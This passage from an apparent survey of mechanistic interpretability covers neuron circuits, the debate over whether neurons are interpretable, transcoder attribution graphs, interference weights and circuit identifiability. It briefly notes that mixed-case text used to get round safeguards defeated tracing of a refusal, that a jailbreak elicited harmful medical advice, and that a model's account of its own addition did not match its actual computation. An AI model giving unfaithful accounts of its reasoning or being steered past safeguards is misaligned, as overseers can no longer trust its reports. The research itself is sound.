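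The negative name movers seemed puzzling because they work against the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) studied one of them on ordinary text and found that it reduces excessive repetition. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. This behavior accounts for about 77% of the head's effect. It also explains part of the compensation after the name movers are ablated, because the head has less to suppress once they stop promoting "Mary".

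*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found the same types of head in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads gained and lost their roles during training, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same. Later searches have found alternative circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small.

These circuits say almost nothing about MLPs. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running and did not try to explain them.

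### Circuits made of neurons

Work on single neurons began before the transformer existed. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected recurrent networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Neurons in a modern model are hard to study partly because there are so many of them. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads but 458,752 neurons.

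Its neurons are also slightly more complicated than those in GPT-2. Most recent models use gated MLPs, in which neuron $i$ multiplies two readings of the residual stream $x$:

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w^{\mathrm{gate}}_i \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w^{\mathrm{up}}_i \cdot x.$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative numbers to nearly zero. The neuron then adds $a_i d_i$ to the stream, where $d_i$ is a fixed vector. The activation $a_i$ can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers often treat these two signs, or poles, as separate units.

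Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out that each pole responds to roughly one direction when the neuron is strongly active. In that range $a_i$ is close to $g_i u_i$, and

$$g_i u_i = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(g_i + u_i)^2 - (g_i - u_i)^2\big].$$

The positive pole therefore depends mainly on the sum of the neuron's two input vectors, and the negative pole on their difference.

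*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier circuit work underrated neurons because it used the coordinates of an MLP's output, where the contributions of all the neurons are already mixed together. Using the activations $a_i$ instead made circuits about 100 times smaller for the same faithfulness.

Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoder features by changing the attribution method. Their method, RelP, runs the model normally but simplifies the backward pass. It treats the attention weights, the scaling factor in the normalisation step and the nonlinear part of SiLU as constants. Like GIM, it also corrects for double counting in products. Otherwise it scores a neuron much as edge attribution patching scores an edge. RelP takes one backward pass, whereas the integrated-gradients version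 they compared it with took ten.

Arora and colleagues tested subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers…", which should continue with "like" rather than "likes". They found circuits using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four templates and evaluated them on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, gave almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the behaviour. Sparse autoencoder features did no better, even though their circuits could include error terms, which represent whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Neurons still outperformed other raw units when the search used no corrupted prompts.

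A short list of neurons is not yet a readable mechanism. Connecting the neurons took around 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. Because RelP holds the attention weights constant, it can attribute an effect to a neuron whose output a head carries forward, but it cannot explain why the head attended to that position. The circuit therefore omits much of what Wang and colleagues explained, though it covers the part of the computation they left out.

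### The Texas circuit

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic researchers had studied the same task in a different model, using learned features instead of neurons.

The search found 257 neurons with high scores for the Dallas question. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which another language model had written, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer in a way that fitted its label. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state.

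One layer 23 neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 such questions. In most of them, changing its activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that the model works out the state as a step toward finding the capital.

The labels fit individual neurons less well. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Selecting 23 neurons by their descriptions also favours neurons that fit a simple explanation, and it leaves out 234 others that had high scores too. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

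### Are neurons as readable as learned features?

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders, which are separately trained, sparsely active substitutes for MLPs. They kept only the most active neurons at each token and trained a linear map to correct the MLP's output. The corrected output changed the model's predictions less than a transcoder did, although the transcoder reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. Some of what transcoders learn may therefore improve reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions.

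Many transcoder features were also close copies of single neurons. Across several model families, these features made up a small part of each transcoder's dictionary but accounted for over half of all feature activations in late layers. They were rare in early layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that these neuron-like features are the only ones tied consistently to the underlying MLP. Their figures support this better for small transcoders than for large ones. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 78% of the features that reappeared in a second training run were neuron-like. With a million features, the share was 48%, and thousands of the features that reappeared matched no neuron.

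Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder across the full range. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski also chose the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected the phrase, then checked the text that activated each one most. The transcoder feature fired on the phrase itself 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never did.

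### Goodfire's argument that networks are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that neurons are the natural units of a network and that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata co-authored the 2020 article that introduced that evidence.

The evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces and V-shaped jets of water also activate it, while round shapes reduce its activation. The older tools generated images to activate the neuron as much as possible, and these images included whiskers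 and fur because the training data contained so many animals.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn. In the retrained model, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes the original model's uninterpretable neurons to an architecture that made the later layers overflow. We learn more from this result about what architecture can do than about existing networks, because the interpretable model is a new one.

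For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that another 7% have two related jobs, and that 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the new percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job, and calls them a rough pointer.

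Much therefore depends on what counts as "related". Cammarata explains most apparent polysemanticity as recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends its range step by step during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Leiphone illustrates the idea with a neuron that starts by responding to yellow rapeseed flowers, then responds to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Chains that long could connect almost any two things after the fact, so the explanation is convincing only where someone has watched the neuron develop in that order. Cammarata reports that the pattern holds in every case examined.

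### How Goodfire tested its descriptions

The November companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), contains more systematic tests, run on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert activations at each step, and the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuits involved, meaning what drove the neuron and how later parts of the network used its output. By this standard, two inputs that look unrelated count as serving one function if the network treats them the same way. Most neurons had either one group or one that mattered far more than the rest, though Tigges and colleagues accept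 that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of an ablated neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
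- A model wrote new text to excite the neuron, and this activated it more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, since even a vague description such as "mentions of ships" separates ship passages from random text. The simulation test is more demanding because it measures how well the description works inside the model. But it applies only to strong activations, where Shabalin and Piotrowski also found neurons most readable.

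### Objections and intermediate positions

Within weeks, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied that the test behind Goodfire's 92.2% figure left out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%.

The reply also measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep loss from rising more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This number rose with model size in all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

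Even a 2.9% rise in loss may be larger than it sounds, because it slightly exceeds the improvement from doubling the width of the MLPs. That improvement is about 2.6%, according to a formula that Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) fitted to the losses of 35 small language models in *Sparse Transformer*. Larger models may follow a different curve.

These counts are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues. A circuit for subject–verb agreement explains only why the model prefers "like" to "likes", while the larger counts cover everything that shapes the prediction. Individual neurons may still be readable, but the counts show that this would not make a whole prediction easy to follow.

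Mixture-of-experts models may also make the case for neurons look stronger than it is. *The Expert Strikes Back* found that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the gap widens as the router uses fewer experts. But inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity in two mixture-of-experts models came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. Cammarata reports similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models, but the detailed tests by Tigges and colleagues cover only mixture-of-experts models.

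The best recent evidence that superposition can produce tangled neurons comes from Korznikov and colleagues. They trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer to be active at once. The model's neurons were easy to describe. When they then trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons.

Cammarata also shrank a layer, but got a different result. Leiphone reports that retraining InceptionV1 with one layer cut from 480 neurons to 10 produced ten readable neurons with broader roles, such as one that covered curves at many angles. The dense MLP had to reproduce everything the sparse one did, while the retrained image model could drop fine distinctions and still classify images. Superposition may therefore appear when a network needs more distinctions than it has neurons for. Neither experiment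 measures how often large language models have too few neurons for the distinctions they need.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) defend neurons without claiming that every part of a network is easy to interpret. They look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel. It looks polysemantic if one considers only what activates it. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Single facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

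In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) proposes that features overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons. This is plausible because each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons writing into a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, neurons could be good units of analysis even though features overlap in the vectors that pass between layers.

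### What would decide the matter

Superposition and recursive generalisation make different predictions about which concepts share a neuron. If superposition packs concepts together arbitrarily, concepts that share a neuron should be no more alike than random pairs, and retraining from different starting weights should produce different pairings. If neurons gain new meanings by recursive generalisation, checkpoints saved during training should show each new meaning branching off from an earlier one. Raters could judge how alike the concepts are in real and shuffled pairings without knowing which are which, which would stop them from inventing a connection after the fact.

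The 90% figure also needs an independent check. The rule for what counts as one job should be set in advance, and the check should include weak activations and cover both dense models and mixtures of experts. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of this claim.

Practical usefulness is weaker evidence about whether neurons have clear meanings. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. The selected neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. A trained classifier can combine many neurons, so it could detect harmful text better even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

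The choice of text may matter most for safety. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. Descriptions based on ordinary text could fail on these inputs. The post also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

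## Attribution graphs: tracing one prompt through learned features

If a model's own neurons are too hard to interpret, researchers can train a substitute whose units are easier to describe. Anthropic's circuit-tracing method does this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another and the output on one prompt.

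### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector $x$ from inside the model, such as the residual stream at one token, and rebuilds it from a few features:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a.$$

Each entry of $a$ is one feature's activation, and the corresponding column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training penalises the error in $\hat{x}$ and the amount of activity in $a$, so most features are zero on any given input. In Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series of online papers, researchers reported extracting features this way from a one-layer transformer in 2023 and from the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

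Autoencoder features describe what a vector contains, but not how an MLP turned one set of features into another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explained in 2024 that a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit that passes through an MLP becomes too large to handle. They addressed this with the transcoder, which takes an MLP's input and predicts its output. Its features can then replace the neurons.

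Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training brings $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ close to the real MLP output at every layer while keeping few features active. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

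Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each write to only one layer produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced all of these to features in layer 1.

### Building the graph

Substituting the transcoder for every MLP gives a replacement model, which is only a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out the easy ones.)

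Errors also build up from layer to layer, so for each prompt they construct a closer copy, the local replacement model. They add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version of it, and represent these corrections as error nodes in the graph. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt. The local replacement model then matches the original's output exactly. This match is not evidence that the two models work the same way, because the error nodes would correct the output of even a poor transcoder.

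With attention and normalisation frozen, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W^{\ell_s\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec},s}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W^{\ell_t}_{\mathrm{enc},t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $W_{\mathrm{dec},s}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\mathrm{enc},t}$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a vector from the source's position to the target's. For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, the edge between them has a value of 2. If another feature contributes −0.5 and an error node contributes 1, the total input is 2.5. The "Texas" feature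 is then active if its threshold is below 2.5.

Freezing makes the direct interactions between features linear, so these edges give exact direct effects in the local replacement model, rather than estimates like those from edge attribution patching.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the edges' absolute values and rescale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If $\bar{A}$ is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

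$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I.$$

If "Dallas" supplies 50% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to "say Austin", this path adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin". Pruning then removes nodes and edges with little influence on the output. It typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

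Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. Completeness is the share of nodes' inputs that come from features or tokens, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens without stopping at an error node. On one example prompt, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while one-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

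Researchers then group similar features by hand into supernodes. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so researchers put all three in one supernode.

The graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers need to test its predictions in the original model. They usually multiply the activations of a group of features by a negative number and measure how the other groups and the output change. Across pairs of features, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later. The case studies are weaker tests because they mostly check whether effects go in the right direction, and Ameisen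 and colleagues usually chose the range of layers where the intervention worked best.

### What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to this answer in the graph. One is a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The other is longer and goes through the state, with "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin".

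Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. In the most convincing test, replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from the same question about Oakland made Haiku answer "Sacramento". The neuron circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a similar intermediate step, so the finding does not depend on transcoders or on one company's model.

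In the second case, Haiku completes a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise and find a rhyme at the end. Suppressing "rabbit" there changed the words before the rhyme to ones that led towards "habit". Changing the same features at any other token had no effect on the rhyme. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time.

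They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked features for the other words, or Haiku does not always plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) looked for the same behaviour in open Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. It counts a model as planning only if the model's representation of a future word both causes that word and shapes the words before it. One test is "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was needed, and suppressing its "accountant" features made that choice less likely. With couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line around it, so Haiku's planned rhymes may not be typical of language models.

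For 36 + 59, the graph splits into parallel paths. One estimates the answer as near 92, and another combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". Together they favour 95. The features that combine the two digits work like a memorised addition table. This extra step is needed because a single layer cannot generally detect "the sum is 5" with features that just add a separate contribution from each number. If such a feature fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because its total input over the first two sums equals its total over the other two.

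The results of interventions mostly matched this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 that the same reasoning predicts. The digit features also work outside arithmetic problems. One of them helps predict the publication year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

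When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. The graph for the answer 95 in that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Parallel paths like these might help explain why no method in the MIB benchmark reliably located a carried 1, although the benchmark used other models.

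These cases are all selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in the successful cases, the published account covers only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Where the graphs fall short

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace stops when it reaches one. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written in mixed upper- and lower-case letters, for a program that searches for passwords. Almost all the nodes on the mixed-case words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people who try to get round a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

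The graphs also leave out inactive features, though an answer can depend on a feature staying off. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which recognising a name suppresses. To explain why Haiku invents facts about someone, researchers need to know what switched those features off. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin" to find out, but they had to know what to look for.

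Features can be too narrow as well. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Grouping features by hand works around this on one prompt, but makes it harder to tell whether the model uses the same mechanism on two prompts.

Each graph covers only one prompt. In a joint review of replications by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors compare the graphs to execution traces, which record a program's steps on one input. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, whereas the graphs show separate lookup features. The reviewers say this is because transcoder training rewards preserving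 information but not its geometry.

A cross-layer transcoder may also hide intermediate steps. In the Copenhagen example, the one-layer transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder's shorter graph omitted this exchange. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the problem in a small logical model with a known circuit. The transcoders represented a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits with the same behaviour, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. This is one form of a wider problem, that different circuits can account for the same behaviour.

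### Adding attention to the graph

Because the method freezes attention, the graphs show what information a head moved but not why it attended to the source token. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it omits the matching step that an induction head uses to find that earlier token.

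Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. Before the softmax, a head's attention score depends on the product of the residual streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, with activations $a_i$ and directions $v_i$ at the query position and $b_j$ and $u_j$ at the key position, then

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j + \text{bias and error terms},$$

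where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge, so researchers know which scores to examine.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys stopped the model from repeating "Sally", and it predicted common names for aunts instead. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to the option that carried "correct answer" features. Shifting those features to another option changed the model's choice. Kamath and colleagues could not trace how the model identified the correct answer, again because of error nodes.

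They also found, unexpectedly, that when Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another set does so if they clash. Haiku does not seem to recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appear to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

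The extension makes steps through the MLPs nonlinear, because Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer to assign edges to individual heads. Their scores also do not fully explain an attention pattern. The softmax weights each position relative to the others, so a head may attend to one token mainly because the others scored poorly. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space that queries and keys share into a few readable components. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) offers an interactive tool for investigating heads. Sparse attention would leave fewer connections to explain, because it restricts each head to a few tokens.

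### Reading the weights without a prompt

In principle, researchers could avoid the limits of single prompts by reading the connections between features directly. The virtual weight between two features measures how strongly the first would drive the second through the residual stream on any prompt. It is the dot product of what the first writes and what the second reads. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature, many of the connected features had no obvious relation to games.

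Their explanation was interference. Features overlap in the residual stream, so almost every pair has some connection. Interference weights are those that do nothing useful for the model's behaviour, or harm it. A large weight between two features that are never active together, for instance, has no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rescaled the virtual weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by how often and how strongly the two are active together:

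$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

This made many more of the top connections interpretable, although it can also rank connections highly when their actual weights are tiny. It also helps somewhat in telling similar features apart. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that seem to represent the colour green. Only one of them changed the model's answer about the colour of grass when suppressed. The other connects mainly to features for colour codes in web design, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about green's code. In a further test on ten small sets of similar-looking features, a language model was asked to pick out the feature that affected the output. That feature's average normalised rank, where zero is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, improved modestly from 0.446 with the usual descriptions to 0.355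 when the language model also saw the connections.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson measured interference directly in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits, about 331 million in all.

For example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". But the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse, but it does little harm because other parts of the model counteract it.

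Turner and colleagues scored weights in two ways. Helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Effectiveness ignores whether the change is good or bad and estimates how far the weight moves the predictions:

$$\mathrm{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

Here $a$ lists the weight's contributions to all the logits, and the variance is taken over tokens distributed according to their predicted probabilities $p$. A weight that raises every logit equally scores zero because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A weight that raises only the logit of a token with a predicted probability near zero scores close to zero.

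A weight's size did not reliably show whether it was helpful or harmful, because both kinds occurred at every magnitude. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

This is strong evidence that interference weights exist in a trained transformer, but it does not make the model easy to interpret. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, roughly 17 times the original model's parameter count. In a random sample, almost half of the weights were helpful on average, so better filtering alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Turner and colleagues think it is more promising to look for different units in which fewer connections matter.

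### Open tools and automated reading

Anthropic's transcoders for Haiku are not public, but other groups have rebuilt the method for open models. The *circuit-tracer* library computes and displays attribution graphs and lets users test the graphs by changing features. According to the joint review, users had generated over 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied the method to GPT-2 small, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended it to models that also process images.

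Training cross-layer transcoders takes a lot of compute because each feature needs a separate output vector for every later layer. Using the software released with *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on both that model and GPT-2. The 0.61 in Anthropic's example is lower, but it comes from a single prompt on a different model.

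A high replacement score also does not mean the replacement model predicts text well. In one experiment from the joint review, further training brought a GPT-2 replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, cutting the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20. But its replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Reading the graphs is now also a bottleneck, since an experienced researcher needs about two hours per prompt. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) automated the step of grouping features for Gemma-2-2B. They record where each feature activates on a few related prompts and group it accordingly. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" goes into a "Texas" group, while one that peaks just before "Austin" goes into a "say Austin" group. They compared the result with a public hand-made graph for the Dallas question.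 The last column of the table shows how often swapping in the grouped features changed the answer for another state to "Austin".

| Grouping | Features | Groups | Completeness | Replacement | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 38 of 49 |
| Automated | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 40 of 49 |

Random sets of features never succeeded. The automated graph's higher scores partly reflect its size, and 21 features chosen by a person steered the model almost as well as its 458. Automated swaps worked 72.8% of the time across all pairs of states, but 18.9% of the time on questions about who painted a picture. These rates are generous because Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups and intervention strengths for each pair and counted the best result.

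In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process, using neurons as the units. They describe each neuron by the prompt tokens that drive it and the output tokens it promotes, cluster neurons that match on both, and have a language model label each cluster. A second model then predicts the cluster's behaviour from the label alone. On the state-capital questions, the automated labels predicted which input tokens mattered about as well as human labels (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78), and predicted effects on the output better (0.81 against 0.65). The system also found clusters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that were responsible for harmful medical advice after a jailbreak (a prompt designed to bypass the model's safeguards). Researchers could use these clusters to steer the model.

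## Whether a circuit is the mechanism or one of many

Researchers usually search for one circuit, test whether it is faithful, and describe it as the mechanism behind the behaviour. But a very different subgraph of the same model might pass the same test, and the test would then give no reason to prefer one over the other. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. Several recent papers are about whether circuits are identifiable in this sense.

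### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One was a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every circuit in the network by deleting everything outside it, and 85 circuits still gave the right answer every time.

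They then asked what the neurons in each circuit compute. Different combinations of simpler logical operations can produce XOR. For example, "one or the other, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" give the same answers through different intermediate steps. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent ways to label its neurons with such operations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

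Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit did not single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry their intermediate values. To test a match, they changed those values and checked that the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different ways of assigning their values to neurons.

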